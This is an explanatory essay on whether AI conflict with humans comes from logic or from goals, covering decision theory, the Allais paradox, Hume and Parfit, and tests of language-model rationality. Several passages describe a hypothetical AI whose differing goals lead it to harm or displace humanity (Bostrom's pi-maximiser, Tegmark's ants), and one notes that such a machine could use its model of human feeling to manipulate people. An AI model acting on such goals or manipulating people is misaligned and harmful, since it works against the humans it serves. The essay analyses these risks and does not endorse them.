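# Would a Logical Machine Clash with Irrational Human Values? Reasoning, Goals and Conflict

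## The claim and the words it depends on

Many people expect advanced artificial intelligence to come into conflict with humanity. One reason people give, familiar from films and television, is that machines run on logic while people run on feeling, so a clever enough machine will have no use for feeling. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend, mostly give a different reason. They think conflict depends on what an agent is trying to bring about, and very little on how it reasons. An agent here is anything that selects actions to reach some outcome, whether a person, a company or a chess program. Saying that a program "wants" something means only that its actions steer towards it.

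If logic causes the conflict with human values, a warmer and less rigorous machine would be safer. But if the cause is the machine's goals, a warm machine with the wrong goals could do as much damage as a cold one, and a perfectly logical machine with the right goals could serve people well.

### Two arguments

The first explanation, the clash claim, goes like this:

1. Machines reason by logic.
2. Human values are irrational.
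3. A good reasoner rejects or overrides whatever is irrational.
4. So logical machines and humans will come into conflict.

*AGI will know*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong from the early ChatGPT period, defends something close to this claim. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) Its evidence is that people trust what they saw with their own eyes far more than what they read, often decide first and find reasons later, and handle probabilities badly. They also value things for private reasons. A street matters to someone because they met their wife there, not because it has 25 lanterns. According to the post, an AGI would discover that humans "can't be reasoned with" and conclude that they are inferior.

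Human inferiority does not by itself lead to conflict, and the contributor explained the link only when critics pressed. Suppose people ask the machine to resolve the dispute over Kashmir, and it finds the parties squabbling over points of honour while the suffering goes on. After a dozen such cases, the contributor argued, the machine would give human wishes less authority than it had before. But in this example the machine already has a plan, and the humans are in its way. A machine with no stake in settling Kashmir would have no reason to mind the squabbling. So the argument needs a further premise about the machine's goals.

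One critic in the same discussion pointed out that a pocket calculator will add even when its owner's scheme is foolish. Another asked why a machine would feel frustration, a specific human emotion with an evolutionary history. The contributor replied that such attitudes might emerge in any self-aware being that can compare itself with others, but conceded that this was speculation.

The rival explanation, the goals claim, has different premises:

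1. Skill at reasoning does not fix what an agent ultimately wants.
2. Agents that want different things may need the same means, such as energy, materials or freedom from interference.
3. Competition for those means produces conflict.
4. So whether a machine comes into conflict with humans depends on its goals, and not on its style of reasoning.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the first two premises their usual names, the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. His example is a machine whose only aim is to calculate the decimals of pi. It has nothing against people and cooperates with them as long as that yields the most decimals. If it comes to expect more decimals from a world without humans, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". The physicist Max Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*, compared humanity's position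 with that of ants whose hill stands where people want to build a hydroelectric reservoir, even though the people bear the ants no malice.

Reasoning still matters in this argument because it affects who prevails. Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals, so a far more intelligent agent whose goals differ from ours would tend to get its way. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) likewise described human extinction as a possible side effect of a machine "rationally using all available resources in pursuit of its goals". Rationality makes such a machine dangerous by making it better at pursuing goals that conflict with ours.

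The third step is the weakest. People with different goals share cities and trade every day, and competition over means leads to open conflict only under some conditions. As it stands, the goals claim shows how conflict could arise without any disagreement about logic, but not that conflict is likely.

### Reasoning, goals and utility

Both arguments depend on words that people use loosely in everyday speech, especially "logic". In the strict sense, logic is a set of rules for drawing conclusions that must be true if the premises are. If every bridge on a road is closed, and a certain bridge is on that road, then that bridge is closed. The rules don't help us find out whether the premises are true or decide whether to cross the river.

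Rationality is broader than logic. Julia Galef, a writer and podcast host, distinguished two kinds in a 2011 talk that *Communicating rationality to the public* reproduces in full. Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs that fit the evidence. Instrumental rationality is choosing the best means to one's goals, whether those goals are selfish or altruistic.

Epistemic rationality requires more than logic, since most evidence makes a belief likely without proving it. According to *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018), which compares how different disciplines use the word "rationality", psychologists have modelled human rationality with logic, probability, game theory and rules of thumb. In AI, rationality usually means maximising expected utility, so a machine that is "rational" in this technical sense need not prove theorems.

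Expected utility is easier to understand with the distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final one. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a shopper who wants chocolate and picks up the car keys to open the car and drive to the supermarket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, the shopper no longer has a reason to want the keys but still wants chocolate.

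A utility function puts numbers on outcomes to represent how much an agent prefers each one. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 0.6.

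| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

Taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 4, so the first walker takes it. A second walker has the same forecast but slightly different tastes, and values being dry but encumbered at 4, wet at 2, and dry and free at 8. For this walker, taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the second walker leaves it at home. Both walkers rank the three outcomes in the same order, believe the same things about the weather and use the same arithmetic. They act differently because the second minds carrying an umbrella more, and neither has made a mistake.

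Decision theory keeps reasoning and goals apart in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls the theory a minimal account of rationality, one that leaves aside which values are appropriate. Some philosophers find it too minimal. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* contains the complaint that reducing human rationality to consistent preferences redefines the word "beyond recognition". Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is completely indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational in itself.

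If "rational" has this thicker meaning, then a fully rational agent could not want just anything, and the first premise of the goals claim would fail for such an agent. Bostrom avoids the dispute by making his claim about intelligence, which he treats as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Parfit's man could have a great deal of that skill. The skill is what matters for forecasting what a powerful system will do, whether or not the system also deserves to be called rational.

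The same distinctions separate two meanings of "irrational" in the clash claim. According to one reply to *AGI will know*, the post mixes the complaint that humans are bad at getting what they want with the complaint that they want complicated things. Misjudging the odds of a plane crash is an example of the first. Loving a street because of a meeting there fits the second complaint, since it is a feature of someone's utility function and involves no error of reasoning.

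### The same question on a chessboard

In chess, we can vary reasoning and goals separately because the rules set each player's goal but leave the method open. Winning is the final goal, and keeping more pieces than the opponent is an instrumental one. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, makes this point about simple chess programs.

| | Same side | Opposite sides |
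|---|---|---|
| **Same reasoning** | Two copies of one engine, both choosing moves for White: partners | Two copies of one engine, one White and one Black: opponents |
| **Different reasoning** | A search program and a neural network, both choosing moves for White: partners | Deep Blue against Garry Kasparov, 1997: opponents |

The two identical engines reason alike, yet each tries to make the other lose. Both aim to win, so their goals can be described in the same words. But each aims for a different final position on the board, and that is what "different goals" has to mean in this argument.

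Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, is a real example of the pair in the lower left. It combines a search through possible continuations with a neural network that quickly evaluates each position. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the search as the more "logical" component and the network as the more "intuitive" one. Both serve the same goal, and because they work differently, the program plays better with both than with either alone.

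An example for the remaining cell is the match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue used a vast search and a fairly crude judgement of positions, while Kasparov relied heavily on intuition. That difference doesn't explain their rivalry, because Kasparov fought just as hard against human grandmasters who thought much as he did.

Conflict therefore depends on the table's columns, not its rows. Chess is an easy case for the goals claim, though, because its rules make one side's win the other's loss. Outside the game, different goals are often compatible, and a person who wants to finish a crossword doesn't get in the way of one who wants to bake bread. Systems that share a goal can also conflict over means. A search and a network that both favour White may recommend different moves, and they might get in each other's way if each could act alone. Better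 evidence could in principle settle their dispute about which move wins, but it will not reconcile White and Black.

### Spock and the Straw Vulcan

The clash claim feels natural despite the simplicity of the table, partly because of Mr Spock, the science officer in the television series *Star Trek*. He is half human and half Vulcan, and the Vulcans are an alien people who try to live by logic and suppress their emotions. TV Tropes, a wiki of storytelling conventions, uses the label "Straw Vulcan" for characters whom writers present as the voice of reason but make reason badly, so that a more passionate colleague can solve the problem.

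Galef took the label as the title of her talk. Her first example comes from "The Galileo Seven", an episode from January 1967. Spock's shuttle has crashed on a planet with dangerous inhabitants, and he orders a show of superior weapons, expecting the aliens to see that they are outmatched and run. Instead, they get angry and attack. Spock calls this a most illogical reaction and says he is not responsible for their unpredictability. The ship's doctor, McCoy, replies that anyone with feeling could have predicted it.

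Galef agrees with McCoy about the aliens but disagrees about who was being logical. Spock had met many creatures that act out of anger, but he ignored what he had learned from them. That was a failure of epistemic rationality, and the plan he based on his false forecast also failed. The same point applies to the third premise of the clash claim. A machine that kept wrongly predicting that people would behave logically would be a poor reasoner. A good one would treat pride, grief and sentiment as facts to predict. It would not necessarily be kind, since an accurate model of human feeling is as useful for manipulating people as for helping them.

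She also asked where Spock's goals come from. Someone who cared about no outcome more than any other would have no reason to do anything, however well they reasoned. She cited a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. A brain injury had blunted the patient's emotional reactions but left his reasoning intact. Offered a pen or a cheap wallet as a gift, he deliberated for about twenty minutes, took the wallet, and later left a message asking to swap it for the pen. This is evidence about human beings, whose emotions set their goals. Deep Blue pursued checkmate without any passion for chess, so a machine can evidently be directed at an outcome without emotions.

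Popular fiction tends to portray machines as unemotional but have them despise humans. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement cites *The Matrix*, in which the machines are disgusted by human illogic. Disgust is an emotion, so the premise gives supposedly unemotional machines a human temperament.

*How rational was Spock?* (Marginal Revolution, 2021) reports that Galef searched the transcripts of the Star Trek episodes and films for Spock's predictions and found that events he called impossible happened 83 percent of the time. *In Defence of Spock*, a tongue-in-cheek post, reasonably objects that the sample is biased, because television leaves out the many dull occasions on which he was right. A commenter answered that a forecaster who gets 365 sunrises right and the one asteroid wrong is still a bad forecaster. Spock's forecasts fail because scriptwriters need them to, so the 83 percent figure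 is not evidence of how a real reasoner would perform.

*On Straw Vulcan Rationality* defends Vulcans in general by arguing that Spock, insecure about his human half, practises the Vulcan discipline badly. Proper Vulcans have stronger emotions than ours, and their philosophy teaches them to understand those emotions and act well despite their force. Other fans disputed this, naming several full-blooded Vulcans who are as stiff and baffled as he is. If the charitable reading is right, though, the ideal Vulcan resembles the person Galef recommends, who has strong feelings, examines them, and reasons carefully about how to get what they lead her to want.

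## Are human values irrational?

People who call human values irrational may mean that the values rest on false beliefs, that they are inconsistent, or that they aim at things not worth wanting. A gardener could face all three complaints. She sows by the phases of the moon because she believes that seeds sprout sooner under a full one. She prefers roses to tulips, tulips to lilies, and lilies to roses. She wants most to keep alive a sickly, scentless rose that her grandmother bred.

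A gardener who sows by the moon because she thinks it helps her seeds grow has a mistaken belief. Evidence could correct it, and she would then stop, since she only ever cared about the seeds. Her tastes in flowers also conflict with one another, and no evidence about flowers would change that. Her attachment to her grandmother's rose involves neither a mistaken belief nor a conflict. The claim that a logical machine would clash with irrational human values depends on attachments like this one being irrational, but most of the evidence people offer for it concerns mistaken beliefs and inconsistent choices.

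### Circular preferences

The usual argument against the gardener's taste in flowers is the money pump. Suppose she owns a rose, and a nurseryman offers to swap it for other flowers at £1 a swap.

1. She prefers lilies to roses, so she pays £1 to swap her rose for a lily.
2. She prefers tulips to lilies, so she pays £1 to swap the lily for a tulip.
3. She prefers roses to tulips, so she pays £1 to swap the tulip for a rose.

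She now has a rose again and £3 less, and by her own preferences she should be willing to repeat the trades. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with the same pattern of three options. One objection is that she would notice the trick and stop, so defenders of the argument have designed money pumps meant to work even on someone who knows every offer in advance.

The argument relies on the gardener's own wishes, not on anyone else's opinion of flowers. She wants to keep her money, but her choices cost her money and bring her nothing in return. The argument doesn't settle which flower she should like best, because she could become consistent by reversing any one of her three preferences.

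### The Allais paradox

Few people have tastes as plainly circular as hers. The French economist Maurice Allais found a subtler conflict in 1952, and economists still argue about it. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) sets out his lotteries in full. They are easiest to follow as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of French francs.

| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
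|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Q | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| R | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 500 |

People choose between P and Q, and then separately between R and S. Many choose P because it makes them rich for certain, while Q carries a small risk of winning nothing. Many of the same people choose S over R, because both will probably pay nothing and S has the bigger prize.

Each choice seems sensible, but no utility function fits both. Write U(100) for the utility of winning 100 million, and so on. Then:

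P over Q: U(100) > 0.10 U(500) + 0.89 U(100) + 0.01 U(0), so 0.11 U(100) > 0.10 U(500) + 0.01 U(0)

S over R: 0.10 U(500) + 0.90 U(0) > 0.11 U(100) + 0.89 U(0), so 0.10 U(500) + 0.01 U(0) > 0.11 U(100)

The two results contradict each other whatever numbers we put in. The two walkers with their umbrellas acted differently because they had different tastes, but no taste for money, cautious or reckless, produces both of these choices.

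In the table, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same in P as in Q, and the same in R as in S. Without that column, the choice between P and Q is identical to the choice between R and S. People who choose P and S therefore break the rule that decision theorists call independence, which is that a part two options share should make no difference to the choice between them.

Allais did not think these choices were a mistake. According to Mongin, he meant the lotteries as an argument about the "rational man" and held that very prudent people would have good reason to choose P and S. The American statistician Leonard Savage, a leading defender of expected utility, made the inconsistent choices himself when Allais gave him similar problems. After thinking it over, Savage changed his answers and concluded that he had made a mistake.

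Psychologists have tried to settle the matter by giving other people the same chance to reflect. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had 29 people make choices of this kind, gave each an argument for choosing the other way, and let them choose again. Breaking independence remained the most common pattern. Experimenters later repeated the test with 147 people playing for real money, and 60 of them broke independence at the start. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of those 60 switched to respecting independence. But 33 of the 87 who had respected it at first abandoned it after reading Allais's argument, so the total hardly changed.

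In 2022, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got a result more favourable to Savage. They asked people in advance which rules they wanted their choices to follow, and 83 percent wanted a rule of this kind. Three quarters of those people then broke it. When shown the conflict, 34 percent changed their choices and 16 percent gave up the rule. So some people who choose as Allais predicted are making an error by their own considered judgement, and others are not.

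Some people may care about something that the table leaves out. A person who takes Q and draws ticket 90 gets nothing and knows that they gave up a certain fortune, whereas a person who takes S and loses has no such thought. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) gives this idea a mathematical form, using a smaller version of the problem. In that version, people prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. If an outcome includes what the person could have had as well as what they got, these choices no longer violate independence. But if we describe outcomes in enough detail, any choices will fit some utility function, and calling them coherent rules nothing out. We therefore need separate evidence that people are avoiding regret.

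The pattern is also less universal than its fame suggests. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reviewed 81 experiments and called it "a fragile empirical finding", most likely to appear when the prizes are large and imaginary. For the version with prizes of 3,000 and 4,000, researchers disagree about how to allow for random variation in people's answers. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, counted the effect only where most choices favoured the safe option in one problem and the risky option in the other. By that test, 41 percent of 143 earlier experiments show the effect and 7 percent show its reverse. In a newer data set with a wider range of prizes and odds, each appeared in 10 percent of cases. This kind of incoherence is common, but how often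 it appears depends heavily on the problem.

### Loss aversion

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. It is part of prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of how people actually choose under risk. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), they described the curve relating money to felt value as steeper for losses than for gains. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) put the typical ratio at 2.25, based on a small group of participants. With their numbers, and ignoring the theory's separate adjustment of probabilities, someone who could lose $100 on a coin toss would want to win about $250 before accepting it. They also argued that the asymmetry is far too large to come simply from people being poorer after a loss.

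Disliking losses isn't obviously an error. If losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases, a person who avoids the loss is protecting something they care about. But a loss depends on a starting point, and someone else can often choose that starting point. Take a person who receives $100 and then has to hand back $50. If they feel the two events separately, the 1992 formula gives the outcome a slightly lower value than receiving nothing, even though they are $50 richer. Someone who would turn down this arrangement for that reason, but would happily accept a plain gift of $50, is choosing based on how the offer is described. We can criticise that choice without calling the dislike of losses irrational.

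### Does rationality require maximising expected utility?

The money pump and the Allais paradox both use expected utility as the standard for rational choice. If that standard is too strict, some apparent human irrationality isn't a fault.

The mathematical basis of the standard is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. In its modern form, it proves that an agent's preferences fit the maximising of expected utility exactly when they meet four conditions:

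- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** the rule from the Allais paradox, which people who choose P and S break.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

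Money pump arguments have to show that an agent who breaks one of the theorem's conditions will lose money, because the theorem itself is not about losing money.

Someone who chooses P and S in Allais's problem, for instance, may end up paying two fees for nothing. Suppose they hold R and pay a small fee to exchange it for S, which they prefer. The organisers then reveal whether the winning ticket is among the first 89. If it is, the person gets nothing and has lost the fee. If it isn't, eleven tickets remain, and the person is choosing between 100 million for certain and ten chances in eleven of 500 million. A person who took P for its certainty may well want the certain 100 million, and pay a second fee to swap back to R. Whichever ticket wins, they would have done better to keep R and pay nothing. (If they prefer the ten chances in eleven, a similar trap works with P and Q.) They can avoid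 the trap by making a plan before the draw and sticking to it, but philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to stick to a plan that one no longer likes.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and others in AI safety used such arguments to predict that advanced machines will not let themselves be exploited, and so will behave as if they were maximising expected utility. Such machines would have the rationality that people lack. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem proves this prediction. The theorems people cite either aren't about exploitation, concern only beliefs, or assume completeness.

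Thornley thinks completeness is the condition that a capable agent could most easily do without. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost album of your wedding photographs. If you were indifferent, a small improvement to either would make you prefer it. But you may still have no preference after someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps can't be maximising expected utility.

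There is a money pump for this case too. You own the egg and swap it for the album, since you don't prefer the egg. Then you swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since you don't prefer the album to that, and end up with something worse than you had. But your preferences didn't force you to make either trade, and Thornley proposes avoiding the trap by never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. Under some assumptions, including that the agent knows which trades are coming and can reason ahead, this policy never requires it to act against its preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions assume completeness, so on Thornley's account they don't work against an agent with gaps in its preferences.

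Defenders of coherence arguments replied that Thornley had attacked too rigid a version of them. Yudkowsky uses the idea to cover a family of results, in which an agent that avoids defeating its own purposes in a particular way can be described as coherent in a corresponding way. This looser version withstands the criticism but no longer establishes all four conditions. Thornley's policy also has the odd consequence that you would refuse the egg minus a dollar only because you once owned the egg, while a person with identical tastes who had only ever owned the album might accept it. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is over whether this dependence on history is a defect or good sense.

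In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Riley Harris's summary for the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, lists three claims that Bales rejects: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding it means maximising expected utility, and that we could then predict what the AI would do. His objection to the third claim matters even if the first two are true, because expected utility theory leaves open what the agent wants.

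A person with preferential gaps is not clearly irrational, and neither is a prudent person who chooses P and S and can defend that choice. The case for circular preferences is weaker, because it is hard to find anyone who defends them on reflection.

### Can a final goal be irrational?

None of these tests touches the gardener's wish to save her grandmother's rose. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, published from 1739, that no test by reason could. The argument goes roughly like this:

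1. Reason discovers truth and falsehood, by comparing ideas with one another or with the facts.
2. Only something that represents the world can be true or false.
3. A desire doesn't represent anything. It is simply a state that a person is in, like being thirsty.
4. So a desire can't be true or false, and reason can't condemn it.

Hume stated the conclusion in its most extreme form when he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He allowed that we may call a desire unreasonable if it depends on a false belief, as when someone longs for a treasure that doesn't exist, or if it leads the person to choose means that won't work. Even then, he said, the mistake is in the judgement and not in the desire, as with the gardener who sows by the moon.

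Hume called reason the slave of the passions because it can tell us how to get what we want but can't by itself make us want anything. He went further than most modern decision theorists, holding that it is not contrary to reason even to prefer what one admits is one's own lesser good to one's greater good. His present-day followers usually add that preferences should at least be consistent with one another.

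Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The case is meant to show that a preference can be irrational even when neither of Hume's exceptions applies. The man knows that pain on a Tuesday will hurt as much as any other and that he will be the one who feels it. He has no superstition about the day, and when a Tuesday arrives, he minds his pain like anybody else. Yet on Monday he would choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. Parfit objects that the day of the week is no reason to prefer agony.

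A follower of Hume can answer that Parfit's imagined man, who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, is inconsistent. On Monday he will pay to move his operation to Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he will pay more to move it back, so he loses money and ends up with the original date. This inconsistency explains much of what seems wrong with him, but it doesn't satisfy Parfit, because the man's reasoning already looks absurd on Monday, before he has made either payment.

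The philosopher Sharon Street gave a different answer in her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She argued that our reaction depends on imagining an ordinary human being with one quirk. If we instead imagine a creature whose whole psychology fits the pattern without conflict, it seems very alien, and it is less clear that it has made an error. The dispute is over whether a fully informed and fully consistent person can have a mistaken preference. Parfit thinks so, because pain is bad whatever anyone wants, while a Humean thinks the only relevant fact is that nearly all of us want to avoid pain.

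Even if Parfit is right, the clash claim gains little, because few human values resemble indifference to Tuesdays. Parfit objects that the man treats Tuesdays differently when there is no relevant difference, but the gardener can say what sets the rose apart, namely who bred it. Some common human preferences come closer to the Tuesday case. People often choose a worse pain later over a milder one today merely because it is later, and Parfit thought this bias towards the near was open to criticism too. If he was right about that, a small part of human values is irrational in the sense that the clash claim requires.

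### Emotion and the Iowa gambling task

The clash claim also relies on the idea that emotion and reason conflict, and that values rooted in feeling are therefore suspect. Galef argued against this idea by citing one of Antonio Damasio's patients, who could hardly choose between a pen and a wallet. In the 1990s, Damasio's group at the University of Iowa designed an experiment on patients of the same kind.

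Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain (*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*). One patient, E.V.R., had a sound memory and a perfect score on a standard test of flexible reasoning, but he repeatedly made life decisions that turned out badly and did not learn from them.

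In the test, the player receives a $2,000 loan of play money and draws cards from four decks. Each card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The player may switch decks at any time and doesn't know that the game will stop after 100 cards. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists the penalties for the first ten cards of each deck.

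| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Net after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay more on every card than C and D but lose players money overall. The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, preferred A and B at first, and then moved towards C and D. So did nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain. E.V.R. and six similar patients kept returning to A and B. When the researchers retested them over the following months, they did no better, while healthy players improved.

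Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that when we consider an option, our bodies react as they did to similar outcomes before, and this reaction warns or encourages us. In a 1997 follow-up, his group measured the sweat on players' skin. Healthy players began to sweat more before reaching for a bad deck, apparently before they could say it was bad, but the patients did not.

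Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that the healthy players knew so little. The Iowa group had asked broad questions, such as what players knew about the game. Maia and McClelland stopped 20 players at the same points but asked them to rate each deck and estimate its expected winnings and the size and frequency of its losses. Players who chose well nearly always knew enough to justify the choice. They reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it, so their choices could be explained without unconscious feelings.

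Maia and McClelland also suggested that the patients might have formed a habit and been unable to break it when the results got worse. Decks A and B look excellent at the start, and Deck B in particular pays out many times before its $1,250 penalty. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation by reordering the cards so that A and B no longer looked good early on. *Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function* (Fellows, 2007) reports that the patients then did as well as healthy people.

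The Iowa group replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) that the hypothesis had never required the markers to be unconscious or to replace knowledge. Several patients had worked out which decks were bad and still chose them, which is hard to explain if knowledge is enough for a good choice. The group added that breaking a habit requires a signal to stop, and that this signal may be emotional. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to distinguish from its rival, because both now predict that the patients will fail to change course.

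Healthy players also showed limited foresight. Chiu and colleagues re-examined the 2004 data and found that players had taken only about 59 to 64 of their 100 cards from the good decks. The players chose Deck B, with its frequent wins and rare large loss, far more often than Deck A, although both decks lose the same amount on average.

The experiment therefore doesn't establish that emotion guides good decisions in the way Damasio proposed. But it gives no support to the opposite idea, that people would reason their way to better choices if their feelings didn't interfere, since people with impaired emotional reactions and intact intelligence did worse. Emotion can do harm in other settings. Bechara and colleagues mention tasks in which such patients decide better than healthy people, and they leave open when feelings are useful and when they are disruptive.

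### What the second premise gets right

The clash claim is correct that people often believe false things and make inconsistent choices. But we can call such a choice a mistake only by pointing to a goal it fails to achieve. Sowing by the moon is a mistake for the gardener because she wants healthy seedlings. The patients' play counts as poor because they had come to win money. Criticisms like these take the person's values for granted, so they can't also be evidence that the values are irrational.

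Incoherent choices are a harder case, because there may be no settled value behind them. The gardener's circular tastes leave no fact about which flower she likes best, so anyone trying to serve her wishes would have to guess or ask. Many people who read Savage's and Allais's arguments changed their minds, in both directions, which suggests that some of them had no firm view until they had to think about it. This makes it hard for a machine to work out what people want from what they do, but it doesn't give the machine a reason to oppose them. A machine that wanted to help the gardener could correct her mistake about the moon, ask her about the flowers, and water the rose.

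## Do machines reason by logic?

The clash claim assumes that machines reason by logic, but a machine built entirely from logic gates can still give illogical answers. The assumption can seem obvious because engineers build computer chips from these gates, which combine ones and zeros by fixed rules. One kind of gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, which is logic in the strict sense.

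### Logical parts and illogical behaviour

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in "Must Machines Be Logical?", a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), that people confuse how a machine works inside with how it will behave. Edgar Allan Poe did this when he argued that a famous chess-playing "machine" had to be a fraud because it sometimes lost. He assumed that a real machine would be perfectly logical and so would never make a mistake. The machine was a fraud, with a human player hidden in its cabinet, but losing did not prove it. Deep Blue was a real machine, and it lost the first game of its 1997 match against Kasparov.

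A program can follow exact rules and still reason badly. Imagine a quiz program that gives whichever answer appears most often on the internet. If more people write that the capital of Australia is Sydney than Canberra, the program will wrongly answer "Sydney", even though it counted and compared the replies correctly.

Minsky also doubted that people think mainly by logic. To solve a problem, we usually come up with possible answers and test them. Logic helps with the testing, because it can show that a conclusion doesn't follow, but it doesn't supply the ideas. He compared it to grammar, which we can use to check whether a sentence is well formed but not to decide which sentence to say. A logical system without a goal, he added, would produce endless pointless truths such as "If 4 is 5, then pigs can fly". (In formal logic, an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true.) So even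 a machine that reasoned purely by logic would need some other way to decide which conclusions were worth reaching.

### Written rules and trained networks

"Machines reason by logic" is a fair description of many AI programs from when Minsky wrote, which were collections of handwritten rules. A medical program might contain the rule that a patient with a fever and a stiff neck needs a test for meningitis. Thousands of rules could interact in surprising ways, but a programmer could trace any answer back to the rules that produced it.

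*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts that first generation of AI with today's systems, which developers train to imitate what people produce. The best-known examples are language models. A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the network predicts the next word of a text well. Developers then usually train it further, using people's ratings of its answers and problems with known solutions. They don't write a rule for what the model should do when a shopper asks which jam to buy.

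The last step of the calculation is simple enough to write down. The model gives a score to every token, meaning every word or piece of a word that could come next, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(A) = exp(u_A / T) / Σ exp(u_j / T)

Here u_A is the score of token A, the sum is over all tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If A and B are the only possible answers and A's score is higher by 1, the model picks A about 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 88 percent of the time at 0.5. The arithmetic is exact, but it doesn't ensure that the scores reflect good reasons. An answer's position in a list can raise its score, as can its merits.

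In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investments with stated returns and risks, replying with one letter and no reasoning. The models' rankings were almost perfectly consistent, and they rejected investments with both lower returns and higher risk. But how strongly a model favoured an option could change when the option moved to a different place in the list, or when a third investment was added that was plainly worse than the other two. These changes affected the model's choice only when the options were close. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model can reason well and still not choose coherently.

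### What step-by-step reasoning changes

Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, a mode that developers call "thinking" or "reasoning". In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without this mode on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem's four conditions for maximising expected utility.

| Condition | Example of the choices | What counted as a failure |
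|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, with the options listed in both orders | Changing the answer when the order changed, or refusing to compare |
| Transitivity | Pairs drawn from a lie that saves a life, a truth that leads to a death, and a silence that leads to a death | Preferences that run in a circle |
| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a gamble between $30 and $10 whose odds changed in steps of 5 percentage points | Switching between the gamble and the sure sum more than once |
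| Independence | $30 or $20, and then a 67 percent chance of each with $10 otherwise | Reversing the preference |

Across model families, models met the conditions more often with thinking switched on. The prompts for continuity and independence told the model to maximise its money, so those tests measure how well a model pursues a goal it was given. The tests of the other two conditions come closer to measuring whether a model has consistent preferences of its own.

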